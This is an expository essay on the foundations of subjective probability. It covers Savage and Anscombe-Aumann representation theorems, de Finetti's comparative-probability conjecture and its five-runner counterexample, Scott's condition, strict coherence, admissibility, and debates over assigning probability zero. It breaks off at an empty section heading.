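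Savage defined "more probable than" using preferences between bets that offer the same prizes on different events. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. If they would rather get Cardiff if Y is 1 and Amsterdam otherwise than get Cardiff if X is 1 and Amsterdam otherwise, they consider it more probable that Y is 1 than that X is 1. This definition works only if changing the prizes does not change which event they prefer to bet on. Someone who would rather bet one dollar on rain than on snow, but two dollars on snow than on rain, has no stable opinion about which is more probable. Another of Savage's axioms excludes such preferences.

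The sure-thing principle then implies a rule for combining events. Suppose someone would rather bet on X being 1 than on X being 0. Both bets yield Amsterdam if X is −1. Changing that common outcome to Cardiff must not change the preference, so the person must also prefer a bet on "X is 1 or −1" to a bet on "X is 0 or −1". In general, if C overlaps with neither A nor B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C". De Finetti had proposed this condition in 1931, and later writers call it additivity.

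### What Savage's theorem delivers

If a person's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, their ranking of acts matches the ranking by expected utility for exactly one probability distribution over events and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. An event is null exactly when its probability is 0. The uniqueness of the probabilities depends on each outcome having the same value in every state. Savage built in this assumption through acts that yield the same outcome in every state.

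Comparisons among a few events would not give exact probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that X is as likely to be 1 as −1, that 0 is more likely than either, and that Y is more likely to be 1 than 0. If q is the probability that X is 1, these opinions imply only that q lies between 1/4 and 1/3. Comparing other combinations of the three possible pairs of values would not narrow this range, because the opinions already determine how all the combinations compare.

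Savage therefore assumed that the agent also has opinions about many finer events. If the agent considers B more probable than A, they must be able to divide all the states into finitely many events so improbable that B remains more probable than A combined with any one of them. Savage argued that a coin, fair or not, can always supply this division. If the coin is tossed enough times, any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes so improbable that A combined with it is still less probable than B.

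Tosses of a fair coin illustrate how such comparisons determine a probability. Four tosses have 16 equally probable sequences. If someone considers "X is 1" at least as probable as any four sequences together but less probable than any five, q lies between 0.25 and about 0.31. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences. If the person considers "X is 1" at least as probable as 307 of these together but less probable than 308, q is 0.30 to two decimal places. Neth compares this to measuring the area of a shape by drawing finer and finer grids and counting the squares inside it.

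Much of this derivation still works for people who violate Savage's axioms elsewhere. Neth proves that a unique probability follows from conditions on simple bets, which have one better and one worse prize. The agent's ranking of these bets must be complete, transitive and additive, and must not depend on the choice of prizes. Each bet must be at least as good as getting its worse prize for certain, and no better than getting its better prize for certain. The agent must also prefer some outcome to another, and there must be enough fine-grained events. Preferences among more complicated acts can be incomplete or intransitive.

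Some of these conditions serve only to make measurement possible. Neth discusses a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. Under Savage's definition, every event is null for the monk, but the monk may well think rain is more likely than snow and have no preferences that show it. This is a problem for anyone who, like Savage, thinks probabilities are nothing more than preferences, but not for someone who treats preferences as evidence of beliefs.

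Savage's probabilities obey the addition rule for finitely many events, but not necessarily for infinite sequences of them. In 1964 Villegas added a continuity axiom that extends the rule to infinite sequences. Villegas also required that no event rank below the impossible one. Mackenzie (2025), in *Subjective inference*, found that the other axioms still determine a unique measure without this requirement, although the measure can then take negative values. Such a measure suits rankings of how strongly a clue supports various claims, since a shoeprint can be evidence for the butler's guilt and against the maid's.

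### Anscombe and Aumann's horse races

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much simpler way to derive probabilities by combining the two earlier theories. Their states are like the results of a horse race for which no odds are given, but the prize in each state can be a spin of a roulette wheel with known odds. An act therefore assigns a lottery to each state, and the agent can mix two acts by spinning the wheel to choose between them.

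Anscombe and Aumann applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to these acts and added two assumptions. Replacing the prize in one state with a better one must never make an act worse, and it must not matter whether the wheel spins before or after the race. If the agent also strictly prefers some outcome to another, then the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Two states are enough, because the wheel provides the fine gradations of probability that Savage had to find among the states.

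The wheel measures belief directly. Suppose one option gives someone Cardiff if X is 1 and Amsterdam otherwise, and the other uses the wheel to give them a 0.3 chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. If they are indifferent between the two, their probability that X is 1 is 0.3.

The addition rule follows from mixing bets. Suppose the person also gives a probability of 0.3 to X being −1, and a coin toss decides which of the two bets they get. This mixture is worth 0.3 to them, on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If Y is 1, exactly one of the two bets wins, so the mixture gives a 1/2 chance of Cardiff; if Y is 0, it gives none. A coin toss between a bet on Y being 1 and Amsterdam for certain gives the same chances in every state, so it must also be worth 0.3. Since Amsterdam is worth 0, this second coin toss is worth half as much as the bet on Y. That bet is therefore worth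 0.6, so the person's probability that Y is 1 must be 0.6.

### De Finetti's question

Savage relied on a gambling device, real or imagined, as did Anscombe and Aumann. De Finetti had wondered whether comparisons of probability needed one. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, traces the history. In the 1930s de Finetti derived numerical probabilities from comparisons by assuming an unlimited supply of equally likely extra propositions. He later turned to bets instead. In 1949 his friend George Pólya argued that numbers should play little part in describing beliefs. De Finetti replied by returning to comparisons, this time without the extra propositions.

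*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) lists de Finetti's conditions for the relation "at least as probable as" on a finite set of possibilities. The comparisons must be complete, transitive and additive. No event may be less probable than the impossible event, and the certain event must be more probable than the impossible one. Every probability distribution produces comparisons that meet these conditions. De Finetti conjectured the converse, that any comparisons meeting the conditions fit some probability distribution.

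### Five runners

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959) refuted the conjecture with five possibilities. Imagine a race with five runners, numbered 1 to 5, that exactly one of them will win. Write {1, 3} for the event that runner 1 or runner 3 wins, and A ≺ B for "A is less probable than B". Someone might hold these four opinions:

- {4} ≺ {1, 3}
- {2, 3} ≺ {1, 4}
- {1, 5} ≺ {3, 4}
- {1, 3, 4} ≺ {2, 5}

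If p₁ to p₅ are probabilities that fit these opinions, then

- p₄ < p₁ + p₃
- p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄
- p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄
- p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅.

Runners 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and runners 2 and 5 each appear once on either side. Adding the four inequalities therefore gives

2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅ < 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅,

which is impossible. No probabilities fit all four opinions, although some fit any three of them.

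To refute de Finetti, the four opinions must also belong to a complete ordering of all 32 events that meets his conditions. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* gives such an ordering, which contains these opinions once the labels 2 and 3 are swapped. The table lists the lower half of the ordering, from the least probable event up, with each event's score under two sets of weights for runners 1 to 5. The upper half consists of the complements of these events in reverse order, so it begins with {2, 5}, the complement of {1, 3, 4}, and ends with the certain event.

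| Event | Score with weights 7, 16, 10, 20, 22 | Score with weights 3, 6, 4, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 7 | 3 |
| {3} | 10 | 4 |
| {2} | 16 | 6 |
| {4} | 20 | 7 |
| {1, 3} | 17 | 7 |
| {5} | 22 | 8 |
| {1, 2} | 23 | 9 |
| {2, 3} | 26 | 10 |
| {1, 4} | 27 | 10 |
| {1, 5} | 29 | 11 |
| {3, 4} | 30 | 11 |
| {3, 5} | 32 | 12 |
| {2, 4} | 36 | 13 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 33 | 13 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 37 | 14 |

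Maclagan's weights of 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22 become probabilities when divided by their total, 75. They almost reproduce the ordering. They differ only in ranking {4} above {1, 3}, and in making the same swap when runner 2, runner 5 or both are added to each side. In this half of the table, that puts {2, 4} above {1, 2, 3}. The ordering still satisfies additivity. Ranking by the weights does so automatically, and the swaps preserve it because each one exchanges two neighbouring events and happens in every case where additivity requires it.

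Suppose someone cares only about whether they win a prize, and ranks the 32 possible bets according to this ordering. Their preferences conflict with every probability distribution over the five runners, yet have no obvious fault. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies the sure-thing principle. The person ranks even a win by runner 1 above the impossible event, so no runner's victory is null, and events with probability zero can't explain the conflict. Numbering the bets from 1 to 32, from worst to best, also gives a utility function for them.

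The conflict can be more or less severe. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, say that a probability distribution "almost agrees" with an ordering if it never reverses a comparison, though it may produce ties where the ordering has none. For the five runners, the probabilities 3/28, 6/28, 4/28, 7/28 and 8/28 almost agree with the ordering, because they make the two events in each of the four opinions equally probable. When there are five possibilities, every ordering that meets de Finetti's conditions has a distribution that almost agrees with it, but when there are six, some of them have none.

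### Why the events must overlap

The four opinions involve eight events. If these were unrelated, like eight separate coins landing heads, any complete and transitive ranking of their probabilities would fit some distribution. The four opinions here would fit if each event on the left had probability 0.4 and each on the right 0.6. If the coins were independent, all 256 combinations of results would have positive probability.

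This is impossible for the runners because the eight events share possible winners. If runner 4 wins, {4}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {1, 3, 4} all happen and the other four events do not. Of the 256 combinations of truth values, only five are possible, one for each winner. In each of the five, the same number of events happen on the left as on the right, so the average number that happen must also be the same on both sides, whatever the probabilities. But the four opinions require that average to be higher on the right.

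This kind of conflict requires logical relations, but a few of them are not enough to produce it. Edelman and colleagues note that with fewer than five possibilities, any ordering of events that meets de Finetti's conditions agrees with some probability. The conflict therefore cannot arise for a whole number from −1 to 1 and its square, which have only three possible pairs of values.

With more possibilities, such conflicts soon become common. Maclagan counted the orderings without ties, treating two orderings as the same if they differ only in how the possibilities are numbered.

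| Possibilities | Orderings that meet de Finetti's conditions | Of these, orderings that fit a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 546 | 516 |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 |
| 7 | 560,043,206 | 214,580,603 |

Of all the orderings that can exist, about 5% conflict with every probability when there are five possibilities, 27% when there are six and 62% when there are seven. These percentages don't measure how often people hold such opinions.

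### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also worked out what de Finetti's conditions lacked, and in 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave their answer a simpler form. His condition applies to any two lists of events of the same length, A₁ to Aₘ and B₁ to Bₘ, in which each possibility belongs to as many of the A's as of the B's. If every A is at most as probable as the B in the same position, then the two events in each pair must be equally probable. As van Eijck and Renne present the theorem, comparisons between events on a finite set match a probability distribution if and only if they satisfy this condition for lists of every length, cover every pair of events, never rank an event below the impossible one, and rank the certain event above the impossible one.

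One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If probabilities fit the comparisons, the two lists have the same total probability. No B can then be more probable than its A, because no other pair could offset the difference.

The other half resembles the proof of de Finetti's coherence theorem. An event corresponds to a row of ones and zeros that marks which possibilities it contains. Subtracting one row from the other turns each comparison into a single row of numbers. The four opinions about the runners become

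- (1, 0, 1, −1, 0)
- (1, −1, −1, 1, 0)
- (−1, 0, 1, 1, −1)
- (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1).

Probabilities that fit must give each of these rows a positive weighted sum, but none can, because the four rows add up to zero. When no combination of this kind adds up to zero, there is a flat surface through the origin with all the comparisons on the correct side. The surface gives a weight for each possibility, and, as *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains, dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities.

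Scott's condition implies additivity and transitivity. For additivity, suppose A is at most as probable as B, C overlaps with neither, and "B or C" is at most as probable as "A or C". Each possibility appears equally often in the two-event lists (A, "B or C") and (B, "A or C"), so A and B must be equally probable, and so must "B or C" and "A or C". The lists (A, B, C) and (B, C, A) give transitivity in the same way. According to Edelman and colleagues, de Finetti's conditions already guarantee Scott's for lists of two or three events. When de Finetti's conditions hold, the shortest lists that can violate Scott's have four events, as in the runners example.

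### What is wrong with the ordering?

Scott offered no argument for why a reasonable person should count how often each possibility appears. Snow gives one, using tickets that pay 1 dollar. A person with the four opinions prefers each ticket on the right to its counterpart on the left, and so expects to do better with the set on the right. But the two sets pay the same whoever wins: 2 dollars if it is runner 1, 3 or 4, and 1 dollar if it is runner 2 or 5.

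If they would pay a cent for each exchange, they could start with the tickets on the left, swap them one by one, and end up with equivalent tickets and 4 cents less. *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2022) proves more generally that an agent's preferred acts systematically expose it to doing worse than it could have, whatever happens, exactly when no probability fits its comparisons. Like the Dutch book argument, the swap argument assumes that someone who would make each exchange separately would make all of them together.

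Snow also gives an argument that does not depend on payoffs. People often compare combined events by weighing one lead against another. If "1 or 3" beats "4", the lead of 3 over the impossible event must exceed the lead of 4 over 1. The lead of 4 over 1 must exceed that of 5 over 3, because "3 or 4" beats "1 or 5". The lead of 5 over 3 must exceed that of "1 or 4" over 2, because "2 or 5" beats "1, 3 or 4". The lead of "1 or 4" over 2 must exceed that of 3 over the impossible event, because "1 or 4" beats "2 or 3". This last lead is also the first, so anyone who thinks leads have a transitive order must give up one of the four opinions. However, Snow needs a further assumption to exclude every ordering that violates Scott's condition.

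*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives a related test for complete orderings. It extends the comparisons from events to rows of whole numbers, which can stand for collections of tickets. An ordering fits a probability exactly when the extended comparisons contain no cycle. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) examines which incomplete sets of comparisons fit a probability when each comparison judges a single possibility more probable than a set of others. In the runners example, four opinions are enough to exclude every probability, whatever the person thinks about the remaining events.

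Similar conflicts can arise even when an agent does not compare events. Van Eijck and Renne study an agent who believes some claims and not others, where believing a claim means giving it a probability above 1/2. Here too, a set of beliefs can satisfy plausible basic rules even though no probability assignment fits it. Adding a condition derived from Scott's theorem rules out such sets. In 2014 they did not know which condition would do this for thresholds above 1/2.

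### How richness excludes the conflict

Nobody who satisfies all of Savage's axioms can have the ordering of the five runners. His theorem implies that a probability distribution fits that person's comparisons among a large set of events, including all 32 events about the race, but no distribution fits the comparisons among those 32.

His richness assumption requires that whenever one event ranks strictly above another, some small extra event can be added to the lower one without closing the lead. Each of the four leads would then amount to a positive probability, so their sum would be positive. But the possibilities on the two sides cancel, so the sum must be zero. If the person has opinions only about the race, the assumption fails. They rank {1} above the impossible event, so they would need to divide the possibilities into events that are all less probable than {1}, but only the impossible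 event is less probable than {1}.

Anscombe and Aumann exclude the ordering with a single spin of the wheel. The wheel can choose at random from the four tickets on the left or from the four on the right. Independence requires the agent to prefer the random ticket from the right, since the agent prefers each ticket there to its counterpart on the left. But the two random tickets have the same chance of paying: 1/2 if runner 1, 3 or 4 wins, and 1/4 if runner 2 or 5 wins. They are therefore the same act, and nobody can strictly prefer an act to itself. Snow reports that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had already shown that adding a finite supply of extra events, such as coin tosses, is enough for de Finetti's conjecture to hold.

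However, Neth points out that Savage's richness assumption requires infinitely many states, and doubts that rationality requires anyone to divide events so finely. Some alternatives work with finitely many states, but they are complicated and less intuitive. One could argue instead that it should at least be possible to extend a person's comparisons among a few events to a richer set without breaking the axioms. A person who has never thought about coins can meet that standard, but someone with the four opinions about the runners cannot, because any extension that satisfied Savage's axioms would give the five runners probabilities that fit those opinions, and no such probabilities exist.

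## Full support and probability zero, from 1950 to 2026

Coherence permits some bets that look foolish. Let X again be −1, 0 or 1, let Y be its square, and suppose an agent prices both at 0.5. These prices are coherent because they satisfy |E[X]| ≤ E[Y] ≤ 1. But an opponent can make the agent buy X and sell Y, which costs nothing overall and pays X − Y. The agent then breaks even if X is 0 or 1 and loses 2 if X is −1.

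The two prices imply that the pair (−1, 1) has probability (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0 and that (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/2 each. The agent is therefore certain that X is not −1, although that value is logically possible. Philosophers and statisticians have both asked whether such certainty is a mistake, and they use much the same mathematics to answer.

### Strict coherence

Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) treats probability as the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Carnap called a probability function "regular" if it gives probability zero only to contradictions. Critics complained that he had assumed, without justification, that degrees of confirmation obey the laws of probability. Abner Shimony, in *Coherence and the axioms of confirmation* (1955), and John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), used bets to justify this assumption.

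Shimony's test for prices is stricter than de Finetti's. Prices fail it if some combination of bets can lose money but cannot make any, even if it might also break even. Shimony called prices that pass the test "coherent" and Kemeny called them "strictly fair", but according to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), many people by then spoke of strict coherence. Kemeny showed that de Finetti's test requires exactly the ordinary laws of probability, and that Shimony's requires one more axiom, which Kemeny called "highly controversial". In Shimony's formulation of this axiom, a hypothesis has probability 1 only if the evidence logically implies it.

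For finitely many quantities with finitely many possible combinations of values, prices are strictly coherent exactly when they are the expected values of the quantities under some distribution with full support on those combinations. Such prices are strictly coherent because any combination of bets at them has an expected gain of 0 under the distribution. If the bets lose money in one possible case, that case has positive probability, so they must make money in another.

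The other direction is geometric. Coherent prices fill the convex hull of the possible combinations. Flaminio proves in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* that the strictly coherent prices fill its relative interior, the hull without its outer edge. At any point on the edge, a flat surface touches the hull, with the rest of the hull on one side. Stakes that point straight out from that surface never bring the agent a gain, and they bring a loss at every corner not on the surface.

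The prices (0.5, 0.5) lie on the side of the triangle that joins (0, 0) to (1, 1). Prices for X and Y are strictly coherent only if |E[X]| < E[Y] < 1. Raising the price of Y to 0.51 meets this condition and gives (−1, 1) a probability of 0.005. If the agent then buys X and sells Y, it receives 0.01 at the start, which it keeps if X is 0 or 1, but it loses 1.99 overall if X is −1.

The same thing happens whenever one claim implies another. In *Sure-wins under coherence*, Bonzio, Flaminio and Galeazzi consider a race with two Italian horses, one of which is horse 1. "Horse 1 wins" implies "an Italian horse wins", so the coherent prices for the two events again form a triangle. Prices of 0.4 for both are coherent but lie on its edge. Someone who buys a ticket on horse 1 and sells one on an Italian win at these prices will lose 1 if the other Italian horse wins and break even otherwise. Giving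 a claim the same price as something it implies amounts to certainty that the implied claim will not be true without the first.

Strict coherence does not conflict with certainty about the logical relation itself. A ticket on the pair (1, 0) never pays, so it is worth nothing and an agent can give it away without risk. The test also detects unwarranted certainty only through the prices it covers. An agent who prices only X, at 0, passes even if privately certain that X is 0, because the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would produce the same price. If the agent also prices Y at 0, the agent fails.

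Strict coherence has a weakness as an argument against probability zero. An agent who is certain that X is not −1 expects to break even on the bet and sees no risk of loss. Telling agents that they "can lose" will persuade only those who already take that possibility seriously.

### Admissible choices

Statisticians came to the problem by studying decisions instead of bets. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, compared rules for acting on data by how well they do on average in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. Economists call the same idea Pareto optimality when they apply it to people instead of states.

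Suppose the agent with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 can choose either X or Y, both measured in units of utility. Both have an expected utility of 1/2, so maximizing expected utility permits taking X. But Y is never less than X, and it is 2 more if X is −1, so taking X is inadmissible.

Full support rules this out. Let P give every state positive probability, let f be an option with the greatest expected utility, and suppose that g dominates f. Then

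EU(g) − EU(f) = P(s₁)·[u(g(s₁)) − u(f(s₁))] + … + P(sₙ)·[u(g(sₙ)) − u(f(sₙ))].

No term in this sum is negative, and at least one is positive, so g has greater expected utility than f. That contradicts the choice of f. Therefore, any option that maximises expected utility under a distribution with full support on the states is admissible.

An agent without full support will not necessarily choose badly. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser note in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) that an option that uniquely maximises expected utility is always admissible, because any option that dominated it would have at least as high an expected utility. The agent can therefore choose a dominated option only when it ties with others for the highest expected utility, since expected utility then permits any of the tied options.

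Probability zero can do more damage in forecasting. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, discuss a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a coin of unknown bias by the proportion of heads so far. After three tails, this forecaster gives heads probability 0. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, so heads on the next toss would bring an infinite penalty. For any coin that can land either way, a run of tails followed by heads has some chance of occurring, so the forecaster's average penalty is infinite. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count avoids this by giving heads a probability of 1/8 after three tails. The average penalty is then finite for every bias, so this method dominates the simple proportion.

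The simple proportion is still internally consistent, because a forecaster who trusts it never expects the next forecast to be higher or lower, on average, than the current one. Polson and Zantedeschi call admissible rules "no-shame" rules, after the philosopher Bernard Williams's account of shame as falling short of a standard one accepts. Here that standard is the scoring rule the forecaster chose, and the dominated forecast falls short of it.

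### From choices back to probabilities

Wald also worked in the opposite direction, from admissible rules to probabilities. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Wald's complete class theorems show that, under certain technical conditions, the rules that maximise expected utility for some probability distribution form a complete class, so there is no need to consider any others.

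Abram Demski explains why in the blog post *Complete Class*, with three actions and two possible worlds.

| Action | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

Neither A nor C dominates B, yet B does not maximize expected utility under any probabilities. If world 1 has probability p, A has expected utility 10 − 9p and C has 1 + 9p. At least one of these is always 5.5 or more, while B is always worth 2. The mismatch disappears if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between A and C. The coin toss averages 5.5 in each world, so it dominates B.

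The general proof represents each option as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. Because the agent can choose randomly between any two options, the achievable points form a convex set. If an option is admissible, no achievable point is better in every state. The points that would be better in every state also form a convex set, so a flat surface separates them from the achievable points. The surface's direction gives each state a weight, and no weight can be negative, because raising the payoff in any state must not lead back towards the achievable side. Dividing the weights by their total gives probabilities under which the option maximises expected utility. In Demski's example, the surface is the line on which the two payoffs sum to 11, and each world gets probability 1/2.

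Demski prefers this argument to Dutch books and money pumps because it concerns the options an agent actually has and shows the agent how to do better, without inventing an opponent. But it assumes that the agent can randomise with known probabilities, which is awkward for an argument meant to establish probabilities. Demski proposes treating the results of the coin tosses used to randomise as part of the state of the world. The theorem also does not determine which probabilities the agent should use. It shows that some distribution would justify an admissible choice, but the agent may have chosen by a different method.

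### A forecast that full support cannot explain

Demski's post originally went further and claimed that the weights would all be positive, so that admissible choices would be exactly those that maximise expected utility under full support. A reader gave a counterexample in the comments. Someone must state a probability p that a coin will land heads, and the penalty is p² if it lands tails and (1 − p)² if it lands heads. Always stating 0 is admissible, since it is the only forecast with no penalty for tails. But if the forecaster's actual probability for heads is h, the average penalty is

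h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p²,

which is smallest when p = h. Only someone who gives heads probability zero should therefore state 0.

Raising the forecast for heads from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty if the coin lands tails and subtracts 0.0199 if it lands heads, so the possible gain is 199 times the possible loss. Raising it only to 0.001 makes the gain 1,999 times the loss. This ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks, so for any positive probability of heads, however small, some increase in the forecast lowers the expected penalty. In the graph of payoffs, the boundary of the achievable set curves until it is parallel to one axis, and the separating line at that point gives heads zero weight.

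Demski accepted the correction but suspected that the original claim held when the agent has finitely many actions. It does, by a theorem that Duanmu and colleagues cite from David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick's 1954 textbook. Suppose there are finitely many states, and the available rules are a finite set of basic rules and their random mixtures. Then every admissible rule maximises expected utility under some distribution that gives every state positive probability.

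Suppose the forecaster may state only whole percentages. The smallest possible change from 0 is then to 0.01, which has the highest ratio, 199 to 1. A forecaster whose probability for heads is positive but at most 1/200 should therefore state 0.

A result that Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 explains why this holds in general. They showed that every Pareto optimal point of a closed convex set is the limit of points that each maximise some weighted sum with all weights positive (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Characterizing Pareto Optima*). If the weights apply to states instead of people, this means that options that are best under full-support distributions can come as close as one likes to any admissible option. For example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are each best under some full-support distribution, and they approach 0.

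With finitely many basic options, the achievable set has flat sides and finitely many faces, which may be corners, edges or larger flat pieces. The points that maximise a given weighted sum form a whole face. If each point in a convergent infinite sequence maximises some weighted sum with all weights positive, then one of these maximising faces contains infinitely many points of the sequence. That face includes its own boundary, so it also contains the limit, which therefore maximises the same weighted sum. The argument fails for the squared penalty because a curved boundary has infinitely many faces, each a single point.

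A limit of points that maximise strictly positive weightings can itself be dominated. Che and colleagues give an example with payoffs for three people, although this cannot happen with two. With infinitely many coordinates, an undominated point may not even be such a limit. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB theorems*, construct an undominated point where no point within a distance of 1 maximises any strictly positive weighting. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds a similar problem in the theory of group decisions, where approximate versions of the usual axioms do not guarantee every person a positive weight.

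### The case for and against a ban on zero

Many philosophers, following Carnap, use "regularity" for the requirement that every possibility have positive probability. Statisticians call it Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

Defenders of full support appeal to learning as well as to strict coherence and admissibility. The standard rule, conditioning, sets the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E to P(H and E)/P(E). If H starts at probability zero, the numerator is zero, so H stays at zero whatever the evidence. If E has probability zero, the formula divides by zero and is undefined. An agent that is certain it will not take some action has the same problem when it asks what would follow from taking it.

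But conditioning also creates zero probabilities. Suppose an agent with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three pairs learns that X is not −1. The probabilities become 0, 2/3 and 1/3, and the prices of X and Y both become 1/3, which is a point on an edge of the original triangle. If strict coherence always required positive probability for all three pairs, an agent would violate it whenever it learned anything by conditioning.

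Shimony's axiom already contains a reply, since it refers to what the evidence implies. Once the agent learns that X is not −1, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain possible. Their convex hull is the line segment between them, and (1/3, 1/3) lies strictly inside it. Buying X and selling Y then yields 0 in both cases. As before, full support has a definite meaning only relative to a specified set.

Under this reply, whether an agent may assign probability zero depends on what counts as evidence. Someone who saw on a screen that X is not −1 may have misread it. If only infallible observations count, an agent is almost never entitled to assign probability zero. If ordinary observations count, it may assign zero to much that logic allows, and the rule forbids only certainty without evidence. This prohibition is reasonable, but it no longer follows from the structure of bets alone.

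Game theory gives another reason to allow probabilities of zero. In many equilibria, each player uses one particular strategy and the others are certain of it, so they give probability zero to every other strategy that player could choose. Requiring full support would exclude these equilibria.

The most serious objection comes from infinite sets. At most n mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so the possibilities with positive probability can always be put in a list, though the list may be endless. Every possibility on an endless list can have positive probability, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But if X can be any real number between −1 and 1, there are too many values to list, so almost all of them must have probability zero. Shimony noted in 1955 that extending coherence to infinite sets was difficult, and Flaminio points out that some infinite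 systems of events have no probability that is positive for every possible event.

De Finetti rejected strict coherence. In a 2002 letter included in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), the physicist Christopher Fuchs wrote that de Finetti's reasons concerned infinite limits and continuous spaces. Fuchs was looking for other arguments against it. His colleagues Carlton Caves and Rüdiger Schack liked strict coherence because it led to results they wanted about bets on quantum measurements, while Fuchs opposed it for "just the opposite reasons". De Finetti's objection undermines the idea that probability zero is always irrational, but it does not apply to X when X has only three values, and an agent can mathematically have full support there.

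### Infinitesimals and ranked beliefs

One way to keep the ban on probability zero in infinite cases is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians have had a rigorous theory of infinitesimals, nonstandard analysis, since the 1960s.

A 2021 theorem by Duanmu and colleagues uses infinitesimal probabilities to restore the link between admissibility and expected utility. Haosui Duanmu and Daniel Roy had already observed, in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), that when the unknown is a list of real numbers, some admissible rules do not maximise expected utility under any ordinary distribution. The 2021 theorem removes these exceptions. Whenever the agent can mix its options, an admissible rule is one that maximises expected utility among the ordinary rules under a distribution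 that gives every state a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal.

The words "among the ordinary rules" matter because, when the probability of heads is an infinitesimal ε, 0 is the best forecast only among real numbers. Forecasting a real number p above zero instead of 0 changes the average penalty by p² − 2εp = p(p − 2ε), which is always positive. If infinitesimal forecasts were allowed, ε would have a lower average penalty than 0.

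Allowing infinitesimal probabilities may not be enough to preserve regularity. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson considered a fair coin tossed forever. The first toss must land heads and so must all the rest, so the probability of "all heads" is half the probability of "all heads from the second toss on". But the tosses from the second onwards are also an endless series of fair tosses, so it seems that all heads should be just as probable there. Zero is the only number, real or infinitesimal, that equals half of itself, so all heads would have probability zero. A defender of regularity must therefore deny that the two series have the same chance of landing all heads. One reason to deny it is that "all heads" implies "all heads from the second toss on" but not the reverse. But then the probability that a series lands all heads depends on more than the kind of tosses it contains.

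Lexicographic probabilities do something similar using only real numbers. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty*, replace the agent's single distribution with a ranked list. The agent compares options by expected utility under the first distribution and uses each later one only to break remaining ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second.

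Suppose the first distribution gives the three pairs probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the second puts all its probability on (−1, 1). Under the first, X and Y tie at 1/2. Under the second, X is worth −1 and Y is worth 1, so the agent chooses Y. The agent still treats (−1, 1) as negligible unless the first distribution produces a tie. If X's payoff rises by 0.001 in every state, the agent chooses X on the first distribution alone, even though X still yields almost 2 less than Y at (−1, 1). But (−1, 1) is no longer null in Savage's sense, because changing what an option yields there can now change the agent's choice.

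The list also solves the problem of dividing by zero. If the agent learns that X is −1, it sets aside the first distribution, which gave this probability zero, and conditions the second. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, notes that if a list's distributions do not overlap, the list can be read as beliefs conditional on events of probability zero.

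The agent gives up continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It prefers 1 for certain to Y, and Y to X. Continuity then requires Y to be better than some lottery that gives 1 with positive probability e and X otherwise. But under the first distribution such a lottery is worth 1/2 + e/2, which is more than Y is worth, so the agent prefers it to Y however small e is. The agent's ranking is complete and transitive, but a single scale of expected utility cannot represent it. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one values continuity for its own sake, since few real choices involve exact ties.

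Che and colleagues prove a theorem about groups of people that connects such lists to admissibility. A point in a closed convex set is Pareto optimal exactly when it survives some series of maximisations, where each step maximises a weighted sum over the points left by the previous step and the last step gives everyone a positive weight. With states in place of people, an option is admissible exactly when it is best according to some ranked list of distributions, the last of which has full support. The forecast of 0 meets this condition. The first distribution gives tails probability 1, which leaves 0 as the only candidate, and the last can be any distribution that gives both heads and tails a positive probability.

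### A continuous number and its square

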